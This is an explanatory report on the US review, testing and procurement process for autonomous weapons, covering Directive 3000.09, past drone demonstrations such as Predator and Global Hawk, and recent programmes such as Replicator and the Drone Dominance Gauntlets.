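# How US defense demonstrations, tests and reviews decide which autonomous weapons are fielded

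## How an autonomous weapon gets from prototype to use

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The United States does not prohibit such weapons. The Pentagon issued its policy on them, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive adds conditions to the testing and legal review that all American weapons are supposed to undergo, so the makers of a prototype that works in the laboratory must still satisfy several officials before a unit can take it to war.

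Outsiders cannot easily tell how many autonomous weapons have gone from prototype to use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for Congress, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has lethal autonomous weapons or is developing them. But the rules are public and fairly precise about who must approve what.

In September 2025, Executive Order 14347 gave the Department of Defense the secondary title of Department of War. Sources use both names, sometimes in the same document. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memo creating a single manager for unmanned systems, is headed "Secretary of War" above the address "1000 Defense Pentagon".

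### Three kinds of weapon

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by what the operator has chosen before the weapon strikes, not by how sophisticated the machine is.

A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, is an example. The pilot chooses an enemy aircraft and fires, and the missile's seeker steers it for the last part of the flight. Software in a semi-autonomous system may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot, provided a person still does the selecting. A "specific target group" has to be something like a particular formation of tanks, not any tank of a given model.

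An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects its own targets, but it is designed so that the operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The usual example is the Phalanx, a Gatling gun that the Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that a sailor normally controls the gun directly and switches it to an automatic mode when there are more incoming threats than a person can track. The Congressional Research Service contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones, but the directive's glossary defines a supervised weapon as a type of autonomous weapon.

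Horowitz's hypothetical example of an unsupervised autonomous weapon is a future air-to-air missile for places where the enemy has cut off communications. Once a pilot launches the missile, nobody can overrule it. It turns on its seeker, uses a computer-vision program to search for a target, and flies into whatever the program identifies.

The AIM-120 and Horowitz's missile might look much the same on an aircraft's wing. However sophisticated its seeker, the new missile would count as semi-autonomous if the pilot had picked out a particular bomber before launch, and as autonomous if the pilot had sent it to search an area of sky for any bomber. Classification can also depend on tactics. The directive's semi-autonomous class includes homing munitions that lock on only after launch, as long as crews follow procedures that make it likely that the seeker will find only the targets they selected.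 Such a missile's classification therefore depends partly on crew training, which cannot be checked by inspecting the missile. The directive partly closes this gap. Under its rules, a weapon with both modes of operation counts as autonomous, and commanders need specific approval to use a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one.

Analysts also disagree about what counts as the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the drone or munition is now only part of it, and that the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. This matters because the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons (nor to mines, unarmed vehicles or cyber tools), so a program that picks targets for missiles operated by others could plausibly fall outside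 it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the existing definitions need only an update.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), of 5 June, ordered the secretary to issue a new version of the directive within 90 days, by early September 2026, and required a review every year. The 2023 wording may therefore change. By law, the secretary must also notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days.

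### The stages in order

Set out in a line, the route from prototype to use has nine stages.

1. Laboratory prototype. The service, defense agency or company paying for the work decides whether it continues.
2. Demonstration. Military users try the prototype for a limited time, and the service or command sponsoring the trial decides whether it is useful enough to take further.
3. Choice of buying route. The programme manager proposes a route, and the acquisition official with authority over the programme approves it.
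4. Developmental testing. The programme office looks for faults and checks the design against its specifications, and the same acquisition official decides whether the results are good enough to go on. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees the testing and evaluates it for the risk of failures.
5. Operational testing. Ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic conditions, and testers from their own service judge whether it is fit for combat. For major programmes, and for others on an oversight list, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the test plan.
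6. Legal review. Lawyers for the service acquiring the weapon decide whether it is consistent with domestic and international law, in particular the law of war.
7. Senior review, for the autonomous weapons that need it. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must all approve.
8. Fielding. The service puts the weapon into the hands of its units, and the combatant commander, the officer in charge of American forces in a region, decides how to use it within the limits of its testing and approval.
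9. Updates. The service that owns the weapon decides what to change and watches for changes that call for new tests, some of which the operational test director can order.

A weapon that needs senior review gets it twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. Lawyers must finish a preliminary review before formal development and a full review before fielding.

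For a major programme, "formal development" starts at Milestone B, the decision to commit to full engineering of a design. For other programmes, it starts after the preliminary design review, an engineering check at the end of the phase in which developers mature the technology and reduce its risks. The directive does not require senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before that point. Horowitz complains that many people believe it does, and that their caution slows programmes down. But the directive still applies to the design, development and testing of weapons, and it obliges the heads of the services to support only weapons that are feasible, lawful and consistent with its standards. Horowitz therefore overstates a little when he writes that it does not limit research and prototyping "in any way".

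The directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the department will develop and then field. This wording suggests, though not conclusively, that a weapon bought finished from a manufacturer would need only the review before fielding.

Production can also start before operational testing. An article in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* lists the activities in the last phase of a major programme as training, low-rate production, operational testing and then the decision to produce at full rate. The factory may therefore deliver some of the weapons before the testers report.

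At the ninth stage, a weapon may have to repeat earlier stages. Any change made after the first round of operational testing must be checked enough to show that critical safety features still work. A bigger change can require new operational tests of the whole system. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the senior officials approved, the earlier approval no longer covers the weapon and both senior reviews start again. For a weapon that depends on machine learning, somebody may often have to decide what counts as a substantial difference.

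### What counts as fielding

The second senior review has to come before fielding, which the department defines as "making a weapon system available for, or placing it into, operational use". The definition applies however the weapon was bought, and it explicitly includes prototyping efforts such as technology demonstrations. If a unit keeps a prototype after a demonstration and has it ready for real missions, the department has fielded it, even if nobody has decided to buy more. Using the same prototype on a test range, in an exercise or in an experiment does not count as fielding, even if it fires live rounds.

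The words "available for" mean that the weapon must be approved before it is on hand for combat, which may be months before anyone fires it. The definition is less helpful for wartime experiments. A unit trying out a new strike drone on real enemy positions is both experimenting and fighting, and the directive has no rule for deciding whether to treat this as an experiment or as combat.

Some of these responsibilities may soon move. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft bill that would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for the testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also create a military command for robotics and autonomous systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has separately proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo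 sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2 December 2026) reported that officials had started setting dates for the plan.

### The buying routes

The route chosen at the third stage determines how many decision points lie between the prototype and the troops. Large programmes use major capability acquisition, the traditional series of milestones, which is slow. *Bridging the Gap* (2025), from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, puts the average time to develop a new weapon system at more than a decade. The middle tier of acquisition is for prototypes and products that a programme can deliver within about five years, and it skips much of the requirements process that major programmes go through. Urgent capability acquisition serves forces that need something for a current or expected conflict, normally within two years. The software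 pathway lets developers work in short cycles in constant contact with users, and Hegseth has made it the preferred route for software inside weapon programmes, according to AFCEA's *DoD Reaffirms Software Acquisition Pathway Use*. The department can also sign prototype contracts under its "other transaction" authority, which frees both sides from most of the normal procurement rules. Such a contract is a way of paying for work, so it can be combined with the other routes, and one drone may be both a middle-tier programme and an other-transaction purchase.

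The directive requires realistic developmental and operational testing for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever pathway they follow. But the operational test director approves test plans only for major programmes and those on the oversight list. A small, fast purchase may therefore need the same tests as a large one but have nobody outside its own service checking how well they were done.

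### Reliable, predictable, and as the commander intended

Three questions about a weapon's behaviour come up at all these stages, and people often treat them as one. The first is reliability, which is how often the weapon succeeds at its task. The second is predictability, which is whether its operator can foresee what it will do. The third is whether its behaviour matches the commander's intent, meaning what the commander wants the mission to achieve and within what limits.

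A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and then dives into it. A commander might want to use one to destroy the launchers of an air-defense battery so that helicopters can cross a valley at dawn.

A munition that destroys a launcher in 95 of 100 trials is reliable, but it is still unpredictable if its makers cannot explain why it selects one vehicle over another and nobody can say in advance what it will do in the other five trials. If it crashes in a field four times and dives into a farm truck once, its success rate is the same as if it had crashed in a field all five times. The success rate alone therefore cannot show that the weapon is unpredictable.

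An autonomous weapon can be predictable but unreliable. One with a seeker that cannot see through rain might complete its task only four times in ten in a wet month. If the operator knows exactly when it will fail, and that on those days it will circle until its battery runs low and then come down at a spot chosen before launch, a careful crew could still find a use for it.

A third version works in any weather and always attacks the launcher nearest the middle of its search area. The enemy abandoned that launcher the day before and moved the working ones under the trees at the edge. The munition hits the abandoned launcher, which meets its specification, and the operator could have marked the point of impact on a map. But the working launchers survive and fire missiles at the helicopters.

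Directive 3000.09 covers all three questions in general terms. Weapons must "function as anticipated", be robust enough to keep failures down, and complete their engagements within a time and an area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. Keeping failures down means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level, not the lowest possible level, while still meeting the mission's objectives. The directive's definition of failure includes a system's inability "to perform as intended or designed", but a system can perform as designed without performing as intended, as the munition did in the case of the abandoned launcher. A tester who checks that munition against its specification would record a success. The strike would not count as an unintended engagement either, because the commander had sent the munition to hit a launcher.

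A weapon can also do what the commander wanted and still fail the other two questions. On a single sunny flight, the munition may strike the right launcher because the light happened to cast the kind of shadow common in its training images. Under cloud the next day, it might find no target or the wrong one. Officers who saw only the first flight could not have told it from a good weapon.

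## Technology demonstrations and what they prove

In a technology demonstration, military users try a few prototypes before the Pentagon decides whether to buy more. The Pentagon made this a regular programme in 1994, called Advanced Concept Technology Demonstration, and some of the programme's largest early projects were drones.

The Defense Department's earlier drone programmes had gone badly. It had spent $4 billion since the Vietnam War on at least nine that it later cancelled, according to *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (1999), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. When the department committed to the Aquila drone in 1979, several main parts, including a miniature jam-resistant data link, did not yet exist. The development cost grew from $123 million to $590 million in about four years, and the Army gave up in 1987 after spending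 about $1 billion. Under the new approach, projects were supposed to start with technology that already worked, and the department would commit to buying only after troops had used it.

Predator, Global Hawk, DarkStar and Outrider were reconnaissance drones of the 1990s that did not select targets and carried no weapons in their demonstrations. Crews on the ground flew Predator by remote control, and Global Hawk followed a preprogrammed flight plan. All four are still useful cases because auditors and researchers tracked them closely and because a prototype autonomous weapon goes through much the same trials.

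### How a project ran

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2002) describes how the Defense Department chose its demonstration projects. The Secretary of Defense's office asked laboratories and military commands for ideas. A panel of technology experts known as the Breakfast Club reviewed the candidates, a council of senior officers ranked them, and the under secretary in charge of acquisition made the final choice. Needs shared by several services took priority. The process followed guidelines rather than regulations, and a project's management plan was supposed to be shorter than 25 pages.

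Each project had a sponsor, normally one of the commands that direct forces in the field. The sponsor supplied an operational manager, who planned the exercises, worked out how troops would use the equipment, judged whether it had "military utility" and recommended what to do next. The same office therefore designed the tests and judged the results. Its verdict had some value, since a command has little to gain from useless equipment, but it was a customer's opinion that nobody independent had to check.

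The trials usually lasted two to four years. If the users liked the equipment, a service could buy more of it through a formal programme, often after reworking the design. It could also keep just the prototypes, which the department called residuals and normally funded for two more years. Otherwise the project stopped. GAO looked at 24 of the 99 projects started by 2002. Thirteen had led to a formal programme, eight had left only residuals in use, and three had produced neither.

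GAO counted the first two groups together, which is generous, and reported that 21 of 24 projects had delivered something to users. One project on urban combat tried out 128 items and kept 32 for further evaluation. Those that moved towards purchase included ladders and knee pads as well as a portable drone.

The eight projects that left only residuals are the most relevant to autonomous weapons. Troops kept using these prototypes even though no service had decided to buy them. Keeping an autonomous weapon ready for missions in this way would now count as fielding, so any senior review would have to happen before troops received it.

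In the mid-2000s the department replaced the programme with the Joint Capability Technology Demonstration. The new programme kept the sponsoring command, the utility assessment and the residuals, but aimed for shorter projects, more central funding at the start and earlier planning for what would follow each project.

### What counted as useful

Whether a project went further depended on an assessment of its military utility, but the department had not settled how to make one. In its guidance, the department asked for "measures of effectiveness", such as whether the equipment helped a unit do its job, and "measures of performance", such as range, but did not specify how detailed these should be or how to report them. GAO found that the assessments varied widely in scope and quality, and for some projects it could find no record of one. It recommended that the department require specific criteria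 for each project, and the department generally agreed.

Good criteria were hard to write, as the Global Hawk drone project shows. In *Innovative Development*, Drezner and Leonard (2002) studied its flight tests for RAND, a research institute that Congress had wanted as an independent observer. The programme office first proposed a formula that combined area covered, targets per day, accuracy, image quality and several other factors into a single score, but it was no longer in use by the time detailed planning began. The head of the sponsoring command set a simpler standard by requiring the drone to make a difference in operations.

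Drezner and Leonard did not think the "makes a difference" formula was a mistake, and the trials gave some support for that view. Users cared more about the quality of the radar images than the number. They also valued being able to redirect the sensors in mid-flight, which the designers had not planned for. A score fixed in advance would probably not have reflected these preferences. But the formula sets no limit on failures, so a drone that crashed on every tenth flight could meet the standard if the pictures from the other nine were good enough.

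### Four drones compared

| Drone | Demonstration | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | 1994 to 1996 | Under $3.5 million per aircraft | Approved for production in 1997 |
| Outrider | 1996 to 1998 | $52 million planned for the demonstration | No purchase; the Army had to hold an open competition |
| DarkStar | 1994 to January 1999 | $13.7 million projected per aircraft, against a goal of $10 million | Cancelled before any trial with troops |
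| Global Hawk | 1994 to 2000 | $15.3 million projected per aircraft, against a goal of $10 million | Approved for development and limited production in 2001 |

Outrider and DarkStar are the best argument for demonstrations, because the department found out before committing to buy either aircraft that neither worked well enough.

Outrider was a small drone for the Army, Navy and Marine Corps. *Advanced Concept Technology Demonstrations (ACTD)* (Mol, 1998), a critical paper by an Air Force major and career acquisition officer, describes how the program went wrong. Soon after signing the contract, the department asked for a different engine and an automatic landing system. By its first flight, the aircraft weighed almost 50 percent more than its design weight of 300 pounds. Because of delays, managers cut the Army's assessment from six months to four and dropped the planned testing with the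 Marines and aboard ship.

Even the shortened demonstration showed that Outrider could not do what the department wanted. The department had wanted it to fly for three to four hours at a range of 200 kilometres, but it managed only two hours. It also needed two cargo aircraft to carry it instead of one, and it could not run on ordinary automotive gasoline. The Navy withdrew. The Army still thought the drone might suit its needs, but the department made the Army hold an open competition. The department had put an earlier drone, Hunter, into production before testing it realistically, and seven systems costing $171 million were already being built when tests exposed faults in the engines and software.

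DarkStar was a stealthy aircraft for heavily defended areas. On its first take-off, in March 1996, it bounced on its nose wheel for about 100 yards, and the engineers could not explain why. They recommended delaying the next flight. Senior managers at Lockheed Martin and at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, overruled them, and the aircraft crashed on that flight just after leaving the ground. The second prototype first flew 26 months later and had flown for only about six hours when the Pentagon ended the project.

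GAO treats DarkStar as a success because the Defense Department learned fairly quickly that the aircraft was unstable and too expensive. Drezner and Leonard are less satisfied. The department explained the cancellation by pointing to future budgets, although finishing the flight tests would have cost the Air Force very little. When the project was canceled, nobody had fully explained the aircraft's oscillations, and its sensors had never flown on it. Stopping early saved money, but the engineers learned less from the project than they could have.

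### Predator in Bosnia and on the test range

Predator got much further. Its design came from the Gnat 750, a drone already built for the Central Intelligence Agency. The maker signed the contract in January 1994 and delivered the first aircraft six months later. In 1995 the programme office sent three to the Balkans. The Air Force had no crews trained to fly them, so the office and its contractors did most of the work at first. According to Mol, enemy fire brought down one aircraft and engine trouble another. Cloud forced the operators to fly low. The drones came home after four months and returned in 1996 with a radar that could see through cloud. The contractor also developed a de-icing system for the wings.

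Early user feedback from Bosnia served its purpose. Predator's makers learned of two important weaknesses and worked on both before the department had ordered any production aircraft. Commanders also learned that they wanted a camera that could stay overhead for most of a day. The sponsoring command declared Predator useful while it was still flying over Bosnia.

The department then sent Predator straight into production in 1997, skipping the development phase, when engineers normally make a design dependable and easy to repair. GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2006) notes that the demonstration had not emphasised either quality, and that the Air Force had to set up a team to deal with the problems. The operational testers had not taken part in the demonstration. Mol points out that the aircraft also kept changing, so the version heading for production differed from the one flown in the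 trials.

Testers put Predator through its initial operational test in October 2000. The *FY 2001 Annual Report* (2002) from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) lists Predator among the formal reports the office had prepared for Congress. Its director, Thomas Christie, concluded that the system was "not operationally effective or suitable". Aviation Week covered the verdict at the time in *Predator 'not suitable,' says Pentagon tester; DOD officials defend program*. FlightGlobal reported that the aircraft had already completed four combat deployments by mid-2001. American forces were using it in Afghanistan when the verdict became public.

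*Flying Blind* (2001), a CounterPunch article hostile to the programme, quotes Christie's findings on problems with Predator's reliability, maintenance and control design. In rain, the aircraft located targets poorly and its communications worked badly. Many of these flaws were well known, and users worked around them, for instance by flying only in perfect weather, AccessWDUN reported in 2002. Crews who avoided rain would have seen little of how badly the aircraft performed in it, which helps to explain why commanders could rate Predator well when testers did not.

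The Air Force's own testers disagreed with Christie and thought the programme was troubled but still effective and suitable enough, according to Inside Defense's *Predator UAV given poor review*. Both sides had a case, because commanders were comparing Predator with having no drone overhead, while Christie, who acknowledged its military value, was comparing it with the Air Force's requirements. The demonstration had shown that Predator was worth having despite its faults. The later test showed those faults more fully, along with the conditions that caused them.

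Commanders could also accept losses because the Predator was cheap and had nobody on board. *RQ-1A Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) System*, in DOT&E's report for 1998, puts the cost at under $3.5 million per aircraft and calls the system "attritable", meaning that the military could afford to lose some. The Pentagon acknowledged losing about 20, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could*. An Air Force official told the magazine that most went down over enemy territory, but that does not show how many the enemy shot down. This tolerance for losses does not carry over easily to a weapon that picks its own targets, because such a weapon can fail by hitting the wrong thing as well as by being lost.

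### Global Hawk's price and its flights

The only firm requirement for Global Hawk, an aircraft with a wingspan of more than 100 feet, was that aircraft 11 to 20 cost an average of $10 million each in 1994 dollars, including sensors. Range, altitude and endurance were goals that the contractor could lower to keep the price down.

The program missed its price target first. By July 1999 the contractor was projecting $15.3 million per aircraft, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2000). The largest increase, $3.5 million, came from strengthening the wings and other structural parts to reach the desired range and endurance. The expected price of the sensors also rose from $4.1 million to $6.7 million. The department now planned for two aircraft a year instead of ten in a single year, so the contractor lost the savings from bulk production. Even at the higher price, the prototype could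 fly for only 32 hours and cruise at 60,000 feet, short of the goals of 40 hours and 65,000 feet.

The price kept rising after the demonstration. In 2006 GAO reported that the cost per aircraft had gone from $75.6 million to $130.5 million in less than five years. Those figures include development and ground stations and are in 2006 dollars, so they cannot be compared directly with the $10 million goal. Much of the increase followed a 2002 decision to switch to a larger model with new sensors. The Air Force now planned to buy 44 of the larger aircraft and only seven of the kind that had flown in the demonstration, so the demonstration's success provided little evidence about most of the aircraft it would buy. Nobody had built a prototype of the larger model, and within a year of starting production the programme had made more than 2,000 changes to its engineering drawings.

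The sponsoring command and its testers first estimated that they needed about 2,000 flight hours for Global Hawk, mainly to measure reliability and ease of maintenance. The plan allowed for 1,200. In the end, Drezner and Leonard count 21 flights in support of military exercises, totaling 381 hours, with never more than one aircraft taking part at a time. The command gave the aircraft high marks. Drezner and Leonard agree that this was enough flying to show that it was useful, but add that reliability was "not as well understood as desired".

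The number of flights a demonstration needs depends on what it is meant to establish. A few good flights may be enough to show whether long-range pictures help a commander, but measuring how often the aircraft fails takes many flights, including some on bad days. A short trial does catch faults that appear nearly every time. In other projects that GAO reviewed, the switches broke on equipment for collecting biological samples, and a floating causeway could not withstand real sea conditions. But 21 flights will probably miss a fault that appears once in a hundred flights, and they cannot show that it is absent.

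Global Hawk also had unusually skilled help. Planning one mission took weeks or months. The contractor ran the flight tests, and a specialist Air Force test squadron at times did half of the mission planning. The designers had expected crews to start the aircraft and leave it alone, like "a wind-up toy", in one operator's phrase, but the squadron's operators found workarounds to make it photograph targets that were not in its plan. The Air Force might never have got this valuable feedback from a conventional programme. But because experts did this work, it did not show what an ordinary unit could do with the aircraft.

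The project's two serious accidents bear more directly on autonomy. In March 1999, officials at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada tested the radio code that makes a drone destroy itself. They did not know that a Global Hawk was flying over California, high enough to receive the signal. The code triggered the aircraft's self-destruct command, and it crashed. The programme lost about $45 million and its only complete set of sensors.

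In December another Global Hawk had to return to base early because of a temperature problem. Heavy air traffic there forced it to use a backup plan for landing and taxiing, and nobody had validated the taxiing instructions. It landed safely, but then followed the plan's instructions to accelerate and turn right, as it would after take-off, and ended up in the desert with its nose in the sand.

In both accidents the aircraft carried out its instructions. Drezner and Leonard write that it responded "exactly as designed" to the destruct code. Better components would not have prevented either accident, so the two damaged or destroyed aircraft are poor evidence that Global Hawk was unreliable. The people in charge had not foreseen how the aircraft would respond to its commands, and because nobody was flying it directly, nobody could ignore a senseless order. The demonstration did reveal two serious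 problems of predictability, and the Air Force changed its procedures after each accident. But the problems emerged by chance, because no exercise had been designed to find them.

### Who pays when a demonstration succeeds

A successful demonstration did not guarantee a purchase, because the services had to budget for new equipment long before they knew whether the demonstration would succeed. According to Mol, the department suggested three ways to deal with this: a service could ask for money late and take it from another programme, wait two years for the normal budget cycle while the contractor's team broke up, or assume success and budget for equipment that nobody had yet assessed.

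Some services did not want the equipment. A system for countering North Korean rocket artillery did well in its demonstration, but the Army declined to buy it because the service was developing something similar. The Air Force had shown no interest in Predator and was reluctant to pay for Global Hawk. GAO reports that the Joint Staff ordered the Air Force to take Predator, and that the president, the secretary of defense and Congress backed Global Hawk. In 2002 GAO recommended that the department consider a separate budget category for such purchases, and that a representative of the secretary approve any decision to drop a proven project that served several services. The department accepted the first recommendation and only partly agreed to the second.

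### Golden Horde

The Air Force's Golden Horde project tested autonomy in the weapons themselves. The Air Force Research Laboratory fitted the Small Diameter Bomb, a 250-pound guided bomb, with a radio, a seeker that could detect GPS jammers, and software that let several bombs share information and divide targets among themselves after release. Before take-off, planners loaded a set of permitted "plays" and rules of engagement. The laboratory called the system semi-autonomous because the bombs could choose only among these plays and could not break the rules. That label is less accurate if a bomb may attack a jammer that it finds in flight and no operator has selected.

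In December 2020 an F-16 fighter dropped two of the bombs. According to the laboratory, they contacted each other, detected a jammer, determined from their rules that it was not the most important target, and jointly selected two others. But someone had loaded the wrong software, so the new target locations never reached the bombs' navigation systems, and both fell on a preset fail-safe point. The laboratory dropped four bombs in February 2021 and six in May. It reported that these bombs received new targets in flight and timed their attacks to coincide.

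Twelve bombs were enough to show that the method could work, but far too few to show how often they would divide up their targets wrongly or how they would perform on a battlefield the planners had not anticipated. The fail-safe point is more encouraging, since it meant people knew where the bombs would land if the new instructions did not get through.

Instead of buying the modified bomb, the Air Force moved the work into a simulation called Colosseum, where developers could test cooperative software for many kinds of weapon without dropping any. The decision seems to have had more to do with what the service wanted next than with the failed first drop. It had used the Small Diameter Bomb as a convenient test vehicle and had no firm plan to put the software into its stock of those bombs.

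## Competitive trials and fast purchases of drones since 2023

The demonstrations of the 1990s ran for two to four years, and even a successful one then had to compete for funding. Since 2023 the Pentagon has bought many small drones and robotic boats more quickly. Companies bring machines they already make or can build in weeks, troops try them for a short time, and the department orders hundreds or thousands. With no long development programme between the trial and the order, engineers have much less time to find problems that did not appear in the trial.

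### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator in August 2023. She wanted to field several thousand autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), officials took the idea from Ukraine, which was using up to 10,000 low-cost systems a month by outside estimates.

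The department planned to choose its first candidates by early December 2023, little more than three months after the announcement, according to Bajak's *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (2023). That was too soon for anyone to design something new. The department later confirmed that it had picked the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition made by AeroVironment, along with two drones from Anduril and one from Performance Drone Works. A second round was expected to focus on software that lets different systems work together, and the department chose seven companies to supply software for autonomy and control.

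The department released little about the systems, citing operational security. Members of Congress struggled to get details, and some possible suppliers called its approach "very disorganized and confusing". Outsiders therefore cannot check what a system had to do to be chosen. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell Bajak whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon for deployment.

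By the August 2025 deadline, troops had received hundreds of systems. T.S. Allen, who had directed Replicator's first phase at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave that figure at a Brookings Institution event. He said the unit had put thousands more on contract and called the result "sort of, mission accomplished" (Aviation Today, 2025). The Congressional Research Service seems to have taken its figure from the same event, so the two are probably not independent, but several other current and former officials described similar numbers to DefenseScoop (2025). The exact total is classified.

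Replicator missed Hicks's goal of fielding thousands of systems, since drones that are only on contract have not reached soldiers. Its supporters reply that it mattered more as a way of changing how the department buys drones (The Washington Times, 2025). They may be right about the speed of buying, but The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that the military had struggled to work out how to use some of the systems. A trial with an ordinary unit should expose that kind of problem before the department places an order. The Congressional Research Service also questioned whether the chosen systems had enough range for the Pacific or could cope with its weather.

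The department was meanwhile moving the work to a new organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, because officials thought Replicator was too slow.

### The boats that collided

The Navy and DIU also planned to buy drone boats, and the software to control them, through Replicator. In July 2025 the Navy held a test off California to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit it from the side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters, which obtained videos, reported in August that the boats came from two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. A few weeks before the collision, another BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while being towed and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The captain declined medical attention.

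A person with direct knowledge of the accidents blamed software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The accidents were failures of predictability as well as reliability, because a crew towing a boat has to know that it won't start moving by itself. Testing the boat and the software separately might have found no fault in either.

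After the collision, DIU indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies supplying control software. L3Harris would not discuss the contract, but Toby Magsig, who oversees its autonomous software, said the company "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of the product. The Pentagon did not explain the pause, and Reuters did not report that L3Harris's software caused the crash. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on either accident. A Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach, between operators and industry".

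That is a reasonable defence of the tests, because it is far better to find such faults off California than in a war. It is a weaker defence of the purchases, because the Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month. In April 2025 the Navy's drone-boat office had publicly praised a successful demonstration of software for controlling those boats.

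### Drone Dominance and the first Gauntlet

In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the services to treat drones weighing under 55 pounds as battlefield consumables, according to SOFX (2025). Defense Daily's *Hegseth Directs Widespread Use Of Expendable Drones By End Of 2026* adds that he ordered colonels and Navy captains to enable their units to buy and test these drones.

The Drone Dominance programme followed in December. It is a $1 billion plan to buy more than 200,000 small attack drones by 2027, according to its website. The programme holds trials called Gauntlets, planned about six months apart, and orders drones from the companies that do best. Losing companies can try again. Most entries are first-person-view drones, which an operator steers through a camera on the nose and normally crashes into the target.

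DIU's Travis Metz, who leads the programme, told an industry webinar that the first round felt "insanely slow" to commercial entrepreneurs and "recklessly fast" by Pentagon standards. According to Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*, the department asked industry for information in November 2025, received hundreds of submissions, made its selection on paper in January and started the trial in late February.

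The first Gauntlet took place at Fort Benning, Georgia. DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program* (2026) names 26 companies that took part, one more than Autonomy Global counts. Soldiers flew the drones after about two hours of training, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. The tasks included long-distance strikes, urban strikes by day and night, and live fire. Forgeprole, an anonymous industry tracker and so a weak source, says the live-fire task was optional and the companies' own pilots flew it for bonus points.

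The final ranking combined performance in these tasks with ratings from the military operators and an assessment of each company's production and supply chain, according to DroneLife (2026). The operators judged how easy each drone was to use, how well they could follow events around it, whether it was practical in the field and whether they liked it. A capable but awkward drone could therefore rank below a simpler one. Because the operators had only two hours of training, their ratings are a fair test of what a new user can manage, but they may undervalue a drone that takes a week to learn.

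Skycutter, a British company, came first with 99.3 points, about 12 more than Neros of California. Six of the 11 winners scored between 70 and 73, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*, so small differences in the ratings could have changed their order. Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026) reported that Skycutter had worked with a Ukrainian firm on a drone that an operator can control through a fibre-optic cable, which makes it hard to jam. According to Forgeprole, none of the scored tasks included jamming, so one of the drone's main advantages may not have directly earned it any points.

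The department planned to spend about $150 million on 30,000 drones, or roughly $5,000 each. By 25 August 2026 its public tracker listed only 22,320 on order and 13,440 delivered, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). The 11 companies were supposed to finish within four and a half months, but after more than five months only three had. The article attributes the delays to a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts that comply with the ban on Chinese components. The department had not formally accepted any drones from Skycutter, ModalAI or Ukrainian Defense Drones, and the tracker marked those deliveries as pending inspection. The reason could be faulty components or just slow paperwork.

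### The second Gauntlet and the bombers

The programme added a qualifier for the second round in June 2026. Company pilots flew the drones in the qualifier, and each company had to bring at least 20. Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026) reports 49 companies with 79 different systems. The 19 companies that qualified went on to Fort Carson, Colorado, where operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 kinds of drone, according to Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026).

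| Trial | Place and date | Companies | Pilots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet I | Fort Benning, February to March 2026 | 26 | Soldiers for the main tasks | 11 companies won orders |
| Qualifier | Camp Grayling, June 2026 | 49 | Company pilots | 19 companies advanced |
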